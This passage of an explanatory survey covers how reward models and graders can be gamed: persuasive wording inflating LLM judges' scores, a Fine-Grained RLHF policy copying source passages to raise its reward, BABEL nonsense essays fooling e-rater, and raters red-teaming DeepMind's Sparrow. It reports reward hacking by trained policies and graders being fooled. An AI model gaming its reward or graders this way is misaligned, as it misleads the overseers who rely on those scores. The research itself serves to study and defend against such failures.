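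### Persuasive wording

Mathematics should be hard to judge by tone, because presentation doesn't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 judges to score solutions for correctness from 0 to 5. All the solutions contained deliberate errors, and some versions added a sentence of irrelevant rhetoric, such as flattery or an appeal to authority.

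All 14 judges gave higher scores to some of the persuasive versions. GPT-3.5 had the largest average increase, 8 percent, with its mean score on one set of problems rising from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o, the most resistant judge, still raised its scores by up to 4.2 percent. Larger models were not much more resistant, and warning the judges about persuasion helped only partly.

These judges are old, and the increases are small compared with the scores that wrong solutions got without rhetoric. Partial credit for sound steps may justify some of those marks, but 3.88 out of 5 is high for a wrong solution.

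A small increase can still have a large effect in training. Suppose a policy writes eight equally wrong solutions, and the judge gives seven of them 3.9 and the persuasive one 4.2. Under GRPO, the persuasive solution gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage with a score of 5, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the score gap. In such groups, a slight scoring bias toward persuasive solutions is enough to have this effect, as long as it is consistent.

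*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer held constant, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much on average as deliberate persuasion did. A filter for flattery or appeals to authority would miss these explanations, and a developer could hardly ban them, because good answers often need them.

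## Labeling errors passage by passage in answers to questions

With span labels, a false sentence can get a different reward from the true one next to it. In 2023, Wu and colleagues turned such labels into rewards in a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

### What the annotators marked

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages that came with each question. The researchers first trained a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 answers written by people. The model then answered about 3,350 more questions, and annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers:

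- passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- statements that the Wikipedia passages contradicted or did not support
- information that the answer should have included but left out

Annotators did not check the facts in a passage they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive. Such passages made up 76 percent of those marked, and passages with factual problems made up the other 24 percent. Three quarters of the answers left something out.

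Two annotators separately marked errors in 300 examples. They rarely chose exactly the same start and end for an error, so the researchers reduced the marks to one verdict per sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons), sentence or answer. The annotators agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant in 83 percent of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92 percent, and on whether an answer was complete in 85 percent. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two people who each called three quarters of all answers incomplete at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

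Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer. They took about as long to give overall preferences, for which they read four answers to a question and compared them in pairs. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes. Conditions were good for careful work, since the researchers had picked 15 workers after reviewing about 70 qualification tests, and the workers could see both the source passages and an answer written by a person.

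### Following the reward through one answer

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives each sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole answer a score on a continuous scale. The reward for token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

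Here k is the kind of error and j is the number of the segment. The symbol **1** equals 1 when t is the last token of that segment and 0 otherwise, so each segment's score is given at its end. The weights w are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Consider again the reply that water takes longer to boil in the mountains. Suppose that the relevance and factuality models judge every segment correctly, and that the completeness model gives −0.2 because the reply never says that water boils sooner. Without the penalty term, the rewards are:

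| Segment | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| "Water takes longer to boil in the mountains." | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.20 |
| "The air pressure is lower there," | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| "so water boils at a lower temperature." | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.06 | +0.74 |
| Total | | | | +1.04 |

If the policy replaces the false sentence with a true one, the reward assigned at that sentence rises from −0.2 to +0.8. With a single score at the end, the training algorithm would have to compare many answers to identify which sentence affected the score.

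The table also shows a weakness in the formula. The greeting earns +0.2 even though it is irrelevant, because it contains no false statement and factuality has the larger weight. (It is hard to predict how the factuality model would actually score a greeting, since its training left out sentences that annotators had marked only as irrelevant.) Any true but irrelevant sentence without a comma would earn the same. The formula adds these rewards instead of averaging them, so a policy can gain by writing more sentences.

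Another experiment by Wu and colleagues tested whether the timing of rewards matters by itself. They trained GPT-2, an older model, to continue web text without toxic language, and an automatic detector rated toxicity from 0 to 1. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the final toxicity. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. These rewards add up to a constant minus the final toxicity, so both versions favor the same texts and differ only in when the reward arrives.

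The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. It averaged .192 before training, .130 after training with one reward at the end, and .081 after training with a reward after each sentence. The same detector scored the text for both the rewards and these results, so they are evidence of faster learning but not that people would find the text less toxic. The researchers also tuned the two versions separately and used a weaker penalty in the one with sentence rewards, which may explain part of the difference.

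### Narrow reward models and a broad one

The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9 percent of the time. A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the answer people preferred 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault.

This is probably right, but the two tests weren't equally hard. People chose the preferred answers directly, whereas the researchers generated the completeness pairs with a rule that compared the passage sentences behind each answer with those behind an annotator's corrected answer. A rule is more consistent than a group of people, so its labels are easier to learn.

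The relevance model labeled 69.6 percent of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model labeled 77.8 percent of sentences correctly. About 68 percent of the sentences used to train the factuality model had no factual error, so a model that never found errors would be right about that often. The factuality model tended to make mistakes when an answer paraphrased the source, so a policy could avoid some wrong penalties by copying the source.

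### Fewer marked errors, but only a slight overall preference

The researchers trained one policy with the three reward models and another with the overall-preference model. The same group of workers then marked errors in both policies' answers to 200 new questions. They found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages in the first policy's answers. Those answers were also more complete in 19.5 percent of comparisons and less complete in 9.5 percent, with ties in the rest.

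The reward models' own scores on the full test set show the same pattern.

| Policy | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Trained on fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores favor the fine-grained policy because it trained on them. The workers' marks are better evidence, but they cover the same error categories as the training. When the workers compared whole answers, they rated the fine-grained policy better in 30.5 percent of cases, worse in 24.5 percent, and tied in 45 percent. With 200 questions, that is 61 wins and 49 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in completeness, 39 wins to 19 losses, is much harder to explain by chance. The study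 therefore gives good evidence that fine-grained rewards reduce the errors they penalize, but only weak evidence that readers like the answers better.

### Removing one reward model

To find out what each reward model contributed, Wu and colleagues repeated the training without one of them at a time.

| Reward models used | Sub-sentences with no relevance error | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
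|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages. This is an early example of a policy gaming a fine-grained reward. Under the reward formula, every copied sentence that the factuality model accepts adds 0.5 and may also raise the completeness score, and no other term penalizes it. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that sank off Italy, the policy recounted the accident, the salvage and the journey to the scrapyard, and gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

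The completeness score almost tripled, but the answers' overlap with human-written answers fell from 44.3 to 38.5 on a common automatic measure. The overlap was 43.1 before reinforcement learning, so by this rough measure training made the answers worse, which Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking requires.

Removing the factuality model had the opposite effect. The policy answered the question about the ship in one short, relevant sentence, but wrongly gave the cost of raising the ship as about $2 billion. In the source, that was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation for victims.

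On their project page, Wu and colleagues describe the reward models as both complementary and competing. The relevance model gives higher scores to short answers, and the completeness model to long ones. When the policy trained on these two and the factuality model, the relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell and then rose. The factuality reward increased throughout. This competition offers some protection because copying everything raises the completeness reward but lowers the relevance reward.

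The balance depends heavily on the weights, though. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average length from 75 to 110 and the share of sentences judged factual from 76 to 86 percent, but reduced the share of sub-sentences judged relevant from 64 to 43 percent. The reward models also protect only against shortcuts that at least one of them penalizes. If the researchers had not thought of relevance, the policy would have copied the passages despite the other two models.

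### No policy tried to deceive the annotators

The experiment did not test whether span labels stay accurate when a policy tries to deceive the annotators. The annotators marked answers the model wrote before reinforcement learning, and the reward models stayed fixed after that. The policy could learn to exploit the reward models' mistakes, but it never received a reward for writing a false sentence that a person failed to catch. The policy was also a small model that mostly copied or rephrased passages the annotators could read.

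At the end, the workers marked fewer factual errors in the trained policy's answers. Nobody planted errors or had experts recheck the marks, so the study doesn't measure whether the remaining errors had become harder to find. This matters because Hosking and colleagues showed that crowdworkers miss more false statements when the tone is confident. Wu and colleagues' annotators were much better able to catch false statements because they had the source passages on the screen, but a developer who collects labels on open-ended answers often can't provide such passages.

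### Marked errors in translation

Translators had been marking errors passage by passage before developers used the method for training. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested it on translations from WMT 2020, an annual evaluation of translation systems. Professional translators highlighted each error and recorded its type and severity. A serious error added 5 points to a translation's score, a small one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyze 25, so a lower total meant a better translation.

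The resulting rankings had a low correlation with the official WMT rankings for English to German and a negative one for Chinese to English. The official rankings came from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German and from crowdworkers for Chinese to English. For the study, crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals also gave each passage a single score from 0 to 6. The table gives the ranks of some of the translations, where 1 is best.

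| Translation | WMT | Crowdworkers, single score | Professionals, single score | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German, Online-A system | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chinese–English, human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, DiDi system | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese–English, THUNLP system | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

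The two columns for professionals are also almost the same in the full rankings. For English to German, one pair of neighboring systems swaps places, and for Chinese to English the only difference is a tie. The raters' expertise therefore explains most of the change in the rankings, and marking errors adds little. In the official Chinese–English evaluation, crowdworkers also compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese text, which may have contributed to the change.

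For individual passages, the correlation between the professionals' single scores and their marked errors was only about .5. This correlation matters more for training than the one for system averages, because the reward depends on individual answers. Freitag and colleagues use the marked errors as their standard, so their correlations can't show which method is more accurate. Marking errors does have the advantage of showing what went wrong. For example, most of the serious errors were mistranslated words and phrases.

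### Choosing the wrong features

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected finer feedback to help with images too, partly because of Wu and colleagues' results. They used people's satisfaction ratings of about 5,000 AI-generated images. One reward model learned to predict these ratings directly. Others first predicted up to twelve features, such as whether an image was photorealistic or distorted and whether it showed the right objects, and then combined these predictions in a weighted sum.

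The direct model predicted people's ratings better. When the researchers used the two kinds of model to select images, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the finer model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure 49.5 percent of the time. When people judged the images on single features, the share of unsure answers was often even higher, reaching 98.6 percent for "funny".

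A controlled experiment suggests a reason. The researchers made up a definition of a good image that depended on only three features: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned these three features predicted the verdicts better than one that learned only the overall verdict. Adding more features hardly helped, and a model that learned only the wrong features did much worse.

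AI models scored the features in both experiments, so errors in those scores could explain part of the poor result with real ratings. A weighted sum may also be too simple a model of how people judge an image. Wu and colleagues had an easier problem, because readers mostly want a factual answer to be relevant, true and complete, while no comparably short list covers what makes a picture good.

### Span-level rewards in 2025 and 2026

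A later study also found that marking passages takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people choose the better of two long answers and highlight what they liked and disliked in each. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. Agreement on the exact passages was again negligible. The researchers attributed this partly to people leaving out marks they would have accepted from someone else.

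The marks guided rewriting rather than serving as rewards. A model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the disliked passages one at a time and then learned to prefer each new version to the one before. Its Elo rating from human comparisons was 1634, while a model trained on ordinary choices between answers reached 1465. That difference implies an expected score of about 73 percent, but it is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 247 points. No comparison model rewrote its answers without seeing the marks, so the improvement may come from the rewriting as much as from the feedback on passages.

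Scoring smaller units of text does not always produce better rewards. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to score smaller units, but still used ordinary preferences between whole answers as data. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers over a standard set of answers, with and without a correction for length.

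| Unit that receives a reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 29.1% | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence or clause | 32.9% | 25.6% | 2,626 |
| Token | 26.5% | 27.8% | 1,940 |
| Short phrase | 34.5% | 31.1% | 2,257 |

Rewards for sentences and clauses raised the plain win rate but lowered the corrected one, so the policy apparently gained by writing longer answers. Rewards for short phrases did best, but only when the researchers adjusted each reward for its position in the answer. Without that adjustment, the corrected win rate was 19.6 percent, well below the result for whole-answer rewards. How a developer scales the rewards can therefore matter more than the size of the text unit they apply to.

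The strongest evidence for rewarding individual passages comes from machine translation. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used an automatic metric that predicts where a translation's errors are and how serious they are. Training with rewards based on these predictions improved translations more than training with one score per sentence, according to both automatic and human evaluation, and was also more stable.

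The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, since released, that was trained with this approach. The training combined whole-text scores with penalties for passages that a model had marked as wrong or unnatural. MetricX, an automatic score that was also one of the rewards, improved for all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators marked errors for ten pairs, and their markings showed clear improvement on seven for the largest version of the model.

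However, the professionals found no improvement in translation into German, even though the MetricX error score for English to German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19. From Japanese to English, their error score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the trained model mistranslated more names, while other types of error decreased. The automatic and human evaluations used different texts, but the professionals still found a problem that the average automatic score would have hidden. The report doesn't include a model trained without the passage penalties, so it doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

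Other recent work changes how passage labels affect training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses people's step-by-step feedback on AI agents that write code. Giving bad steps less weight would only make the policy learn less from them, so the training method also makes those steps less likely. *Features as Rewards* (2026) finds names and other details that may be false and rewards the policy for how it deals with them. The reward is computed from the original model's internal activity, so the policy can't raise it by changing its own.

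Rewards for different qualities still conflict. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write well without making statements its source didn't support. They gave an answer a reward of 1 if a detector found no unsupported passage. Otherwise, the reward was minus the share of the text the detector had marked, and good writing earned nothing extra. Compared with a weighted sum of the rewards, this rule produced fewer unsupported summaries, but slightly more unsupported answers to questions and worse creative writing.

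Training the detector on marked passages as well as verdicts on whole answers made it much better at locating errors, but barely better at telling which answers contained one. On the question-answering test, the share of answers with unsupported statements fell from 3.29 percent before the policy's training to 1.02 percent after it. The detector that had supplied the rewards also measured these shares, and on a separate human-labeled test set it missed about 28 percent of the answers with unsupported statements. The measured share would also fall if the policy had learned to make only the kinds of error the detector misses.

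## Essays written to satisfy scoring machines and rubrics

Students and teachers have adapted essays to known scoring rules for decades. Much of the research on this concerns e-rater, a program that Educational Testing Service (ETS) built to score essays in exams such as the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools. E-rater measures features such as grammar errors, sentence variety and word rarity, and combines them into a score using linear regression.

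### Experts against e-rater

Years before ETS began using e-rater on GRE essays in 2008, Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to try to fool the program, a study they reported in *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing assessment specialists. The researchers gave them a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and asked for two essays on each topic, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers then marked the 63 essays on the same 1-to-6 scale, without knowing whether the writer had been trying for too high or too low a score.

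The writers predicted an undeservedly high score for 30 essays, and e-rater scored 26 of them above the readers' average. The gap was at least one point for 20 essays and at least two points for eight. Attempts to get an undeservedly low score worked for only 10 of 24 essays. Low scores were probably harder to get because writers can easily put the features that e-rater measures into a bad essay but can hardly keep them out of a good one.

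The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs, either word for word or with the first sentence reworded, a few key words replaced and the other sentences reordered. Rambling and faulty logic also went undetected if the essay kept using relevant words and complex sentences.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research, includes results from the same period for GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to fool anyone. The table shows how often two scores for an essay were within one point of each other.

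| Scores compared | Ordinary essays | Essays written to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| A human reader and e-rater | 93% | 65% |

The writers were trying to make e-rater's scores differ from human scores, so some drop in agreement was likely, but no one could have predicted its size from the 93 percent figure. ETS later added filters for off-topic and repetitive essays.

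### Grammatical nonsense

The writing researcher Les Perelman took the idea further with BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. Given the keyword "privacy", it produced an essay with sentences such as "Humankind will always subjugate privateness." The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that a commercial scoring program gave this essay 5.4 out of 6, with strong marks for "focus and meaning" and "language use and style", so scoring the criteria separately offered no protection in this case.

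ETS researchers responded by building a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They first generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave many more 3s on three of the five exam tasks, but a 3 was still far too high. In a real GRE, a human would also have scored the essay. When e-rater's score is far from the human one, ETS sends the essay to more human raters and typically discards e-rater's score.

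The BABEL essays scored well partly because of their vocabulary. Their scores on e-rater's measure of vocabulary sophistication did not overlap with those of comparable student essays. But a linear formula doesn't check for abnormal values, so if rarer words raise the score within the normal range, they keep raising it far outside that range.

The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case. It used the same features as e-rater, but to detect combinations typical of BABEL. After training on 165,070 essays, about half of them from BABEL, it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had given all but one of those 90 a score of 1 or lower or had found them impossible to score. E-rater's features had therefore contained enough information to identify the nonsense, but the scoring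 formula had counted some of that information in the essays' favor.

Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could use BABEL in an exam. He had built BABEL to show that the scoring programs rely on numerical stand-ins for good writing, which students could insert into an incoherent essay themselves. The objection is fair, and Cahill and colleagues concede part of it when they say they expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to detect.

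Essays written to satisfy a scoring machine may also gain less from the trick, though. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) tested a tactic students could use, memorizing impressive synonyms. They replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90 percent of the essays. The tactic would rarely be worth the effort for a student with limited memory and exam time, but a policy in training doesn't have those limits.

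### Signs of quality and parts of quality

Length and rare words correlate with good writing. In a timed exam, better writers tend to write more, so a program that rewards length will often rank ordinary essays correctly. But readers don't value length itself, and copying a paragraph makes an essay longer without making it better.

The rubric criterion "supports its claims with evidence" describes only part of what makes an essay good. A student who works on it will usually improve the essay, but may cite plenty of evidence and still misunderstand the topic.

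To tell whether a feature is part of an essay's quality or only correlates with it, one can change only that feature and ask whether a careful reader would think more of the essay. If the feature is only a correlate, a developer can replace it with a better measurement. Evidence is part of quality, but measuring it better won't reveal that an essay misunderstands the topic, so the developer needs another criterion or a judgment of the whole essay.

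A rubric can list sensible criteria while the scorer measures correlates of them. "Language use and style" is a real part of essay quality, yet the commercial program gave a BABEL essay strong marks for it. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite research in which content explained only 1 to 6 percent of the variation in scores from Criterion, an ETS program based on e-rater.

### Graders built on language models

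Language models should be better than e-rater at measuring what a criterion names, since they can respond to meaning. But research is divided on how well they withstand manipulation, as *Inside the Scorer* (2026) notes. Simple tricks worked on older models. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that duplicating the text of a response raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale when the grader was built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

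A newer grader did much better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system in which GPT-5 models look for specified behaviors in a response and a regression combines the findings into a score from 1 to 5. Students read or watched scenarios, such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project, and explained what they would do. The researchers then altered 545 of the students' responses and scored them again.

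| Change to the response | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| Whole response repeated | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added | 66.0 | 3.28 |
| Submitted for another question on the same skill | 54.0 | 2.38 |
| Submitted for a question on a different skill | 54.0 | 1.69 |

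Length alone no longer raised the score, and repetition lowered it. Spelling errors made little difference until the researchers changed about a third of the characters. The stock phrase, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", raised the score slightly. Unlike a copied paragraph, the phrase mentions something the test is meant to measure, but a student can memorize it and add it to almost any response.

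Walsh and Ivan reasonably take the low scores for mismatched responses as a sign that the grader works. But a response that addressed the right skill and answered the wrong question still kept about two thirds of the points above the minimum. A coached student could prepare a general answer about collaboration and expect much of the credit. The researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they tried only one stock phrase. Someone who could try thousands and keep the best would probably gain more than 0.17 points.

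Students can exploit what a scoring criterion leaves out. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines an automated grader for one-line answers, such as a diagnosis, on a medical exam. The grader compares each new answer with answers that people have already marked and copies the mark of the most similar one. A student who isn't sure of the diagnosis can list several. The exam's rules count a list as wrong if it includes an incorrect answer, but the grader often accepted such lists.

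The researchers then added examples of gaming, marked as wrong, to the grader's training data. They trained one version on examples of all three tactics and another without examples of the tactic being tested, to see whether the defense would work against a new tactic. The table shows the percentage of gaming answers that each grader accepted.

| Tactic | Original grader | Trained on all three tactics | Trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
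|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Right and wrong answers listed together | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 1 |

Training the grader on other tactics helped a lot against lists and summaries but not at all against copied words. GPT-4, now an old model, almost never accepted a list, but it accepted copied words more often than the original grader did. The researchers gave it only 100 examples of each tactic, so its figures are rough. Still, a grader that is better overall may have a new weakness.

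All these tests used tactics that people had devised in advance. *Review Arcade* (2026) comes closer to optimization, though it used research papers instead of essays. A language model revised the papers over ten rounds in response to an AI reviewer's comments. When the model was not allowed to invent evidence, average scores rose significantly, with 36 percent of papers gaining, 22 percent losing and the rest unchanged. The researchers could not tell whether these gains came from better papers or from gaming the reviewer. They were surprised that scores did not rise substantially when the model was free to invent evidence.

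### Memorized passages and coaching

A human marker will notice a paragraph that appears four times, but memorized text is harder to deal with because it can be good prose. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied shell language, the testers' term for prepared sentences that fit around almost any argument, such as "The author's conclusion rests on several assumptions that deserve closer examination." Such sentences make an essay longer and more fluent before the student has thought about the topic.

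*TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, summarizes research on GRE essays. It reports that human raters treated such text neutrally, while e-rater may have scored it too generously. One sign of this was that e-rater gave Chinese test takers much higher scores than human raters did. That gap could have other causes, and a blog's summary is weak evidence. Still, the difference in how they treated the text is plausible, because a person can recognize and disregard a sentence that would fit any essay.

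Coaching can also target the guide that human markers use. Australian schoolchildren take the NAPLAN tests, which include persuasive and narrative writing, in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Cahill and colleagues recount that a plan to have machines mark the writing by 2020 drew criticism and was postponed indefinitely. Human markers follow a published guide with separate scores for qualities such as vocabulary, paragraphing and spelling, and a teacher can drill pupils in each. Some of this drilling is good teaching, and whether the rest is gaming depends on how it affects the pupils' other writing.

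Test scores are weak evidence of whether coaching improves students' other writing. In the ETS study of 1,700 prospective graduate students, trained raters also marked writing the students had done for their courses. These marks correlated .38 with the combined scores of two human readers on the GRE essays and .24 with e-rater's scores, so the test scores accounted for about 14 and 6 percent of the variation in the coursework marks. These figures don't prove that the test was poor, because coursework is a different task from a timed essay and errors in both sets of marks weaken the correlation. But with correlations this low, coaching could raise a test score without improving a student's other writing. Finding out whether it does would require comparing coached and uncoached students on their writing outside the test, with markers who don't use the test's guide.

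### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that the total score can be wrong even when markers apply every criterion accurately and nobody tries to fool them. He discusses university work with no single correct answer, such as essays and designs. He reports that experienced markers sometimes find a piece brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them.

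A checklist makes the second case easy to construct. Imagine that an essay about traffic must state a position, give two reasons, support each with an example, answer an objection, use linking words and contain no language errors. A student writes:

> The high street should be closed to cars. First, this would be good for people's health. For example, my uncle walks every day and is never ill. Second, it would help the environment. For example, many polar bears are losing their homes. Some people say that shops would lose customers. However, they are wrong, because shops are an important part of any town.

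The essay includes every item on the checklist but is still poor, because its examples barely support its reasons and its reply to the objection doesn't address it. A teacher could tighten the criterion to "answers an objection convincingly", but the marker would then have to judge the argument as a whole, which the checklist was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sadler gives several reasons why this happens. Any list of criteria is a sample. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, whereas he collected more than 50 from published lists. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words. Criteria can also interact, as the examples and reasons do in the essay about traffic. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, and adding up separate scores leaves out all of these interactions.

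When the criterion scores don't add up to the grade markers think is right, they often adjust the scores until they do. In the data, this would look like a halo effect. If the mismatch comes from a quality that isn't among the criteria, markers cannot openly give credit or take off marks for it, because publishing the criteria amounts to promising that nothing else will count.

Sadler proposes a strict test for a set of criteria. It should be impossible to find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, or work that is strong on all of them but not of high quality. A rubric that fails the first part is unfair to unusual writers. The second part matters more for gaming, because a student or a policy that optimizes against the rubric is in effect searching for work that scores well without being good.

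Sadler's evidence is limited because it comes mainly from conversations with academics, and he does not estimate how often overall judgments and criterion scores disagree. A marker who finds an essay better than its criterion scores may have noticed a quality that nobody listed, or may just have been charmed. Sadler accepts that overall judgments have well-documented faults, including the effects of fatigue, bias, and the quality of the previous essay.

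He also knew of the research in which formulas outperformed experts, but he argues that it doesn't apply to grading, because no later outcome, such as job performance, can confirm an essay's grade. Testing a formula against overall judgments would assume that those judgments are right, which is the point in dispute. This is a good reason not to treat the success of simple sums in hiring as proof that rubrics grade essays well, but it doesn't support overall marks either.

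### The case for publishing criteria

Sadler himself lists the main arguments for publishing criteria, which are that students know what the task requires before they start, markers judge everyone's work against the same fixed standard instead of against classmates' work, students can see where their grades came from, and feedback is faster. In a code of practice quoted in *Mark My Words*, Britain's national quality agency similarly asks universities to make information on assessment clear and accessible, to reduce inconsistency and the perception of unfairness.

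A rubric gives a student more to work with than a bare "58 percent", and a better basis for an appeal, but it doesn't guarantee consistent marking. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes Estonia's school-leaving essay exam, in which two experts mark each essay under a national rubric and a third steps in if they differ by more than 30 percent. In 2024, 8.5 percent of 7,672 essays needed a third marker, and 60 percent of the 96 appeals led to a higher score. The exam offers no comparison with marking without a rubric. In the Pearson experiment, scoring traits separately improved exact agreement only slightly over holistic scoring.

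The feedback is also less precise than it looks. Sadler observes that markers often agree on a grade but disagree about the criteria behind it. Two markers might both give an essay a B, one because of weak evidence and the other because of weak structure, so the advice the student gets depends on who marked it.

Fairness to students is still a strong reason to publish criteria, even though knowing them makes gaming easier. One compromise is to publish them but reserve some marks for the work as a whole, similar to the army's final interview score. Sadler objects that an overall mark double-counts whatever the other criteria cover. With human markers, that may be acceptable because an overall mark lets them take marks off the essay about traffic.

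## Rubrics and checklists as training rewards

Before language models could score long checklists, developers asked people about one rule at a time. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. DeepMind wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". A rater received one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then said whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. One reward model learned to predict these choices, and another learned to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. The training reward added the preference score to the average of the rule scores.

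The researchers also compared specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. Two raters judged each conversation both ways. Their agreement was .53 on whether any specific harm rule had been broken and .37 on the general rule, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95 percent intervals (.47 to .59 and .29 to .46) don't overlap. A reward model that checked rule by rule also detected violations better than one that checked for harm in general, with an AUC of .85 against .77. With half as much training data, its AUC was still higher, at .81.

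Training Sparrow on preferences alone made people like its replies more, but also made it easier to talk into breaking rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, and people still clearly preferred its replies to the untrained model's. When people tried to make the final version break a targeted rule, it did so in 8 percent of conversations. That version also chose the best of eight candidate replies.

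The rules still missed some harms. Raters probed the general rule in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of these contained a harm that no specific rule covered. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet its bias toward stereotyped answers on one set of ambiguous questions rose from .05 to .10 during training, on a scale from −1 to 1. Glaese and colleagues attribute much of this increase to the model becoming less likely to answer that it didn't know. Raters judged one conversation at a time, so they could not notice a tendency that only shows up across many.

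### A rubric for every question

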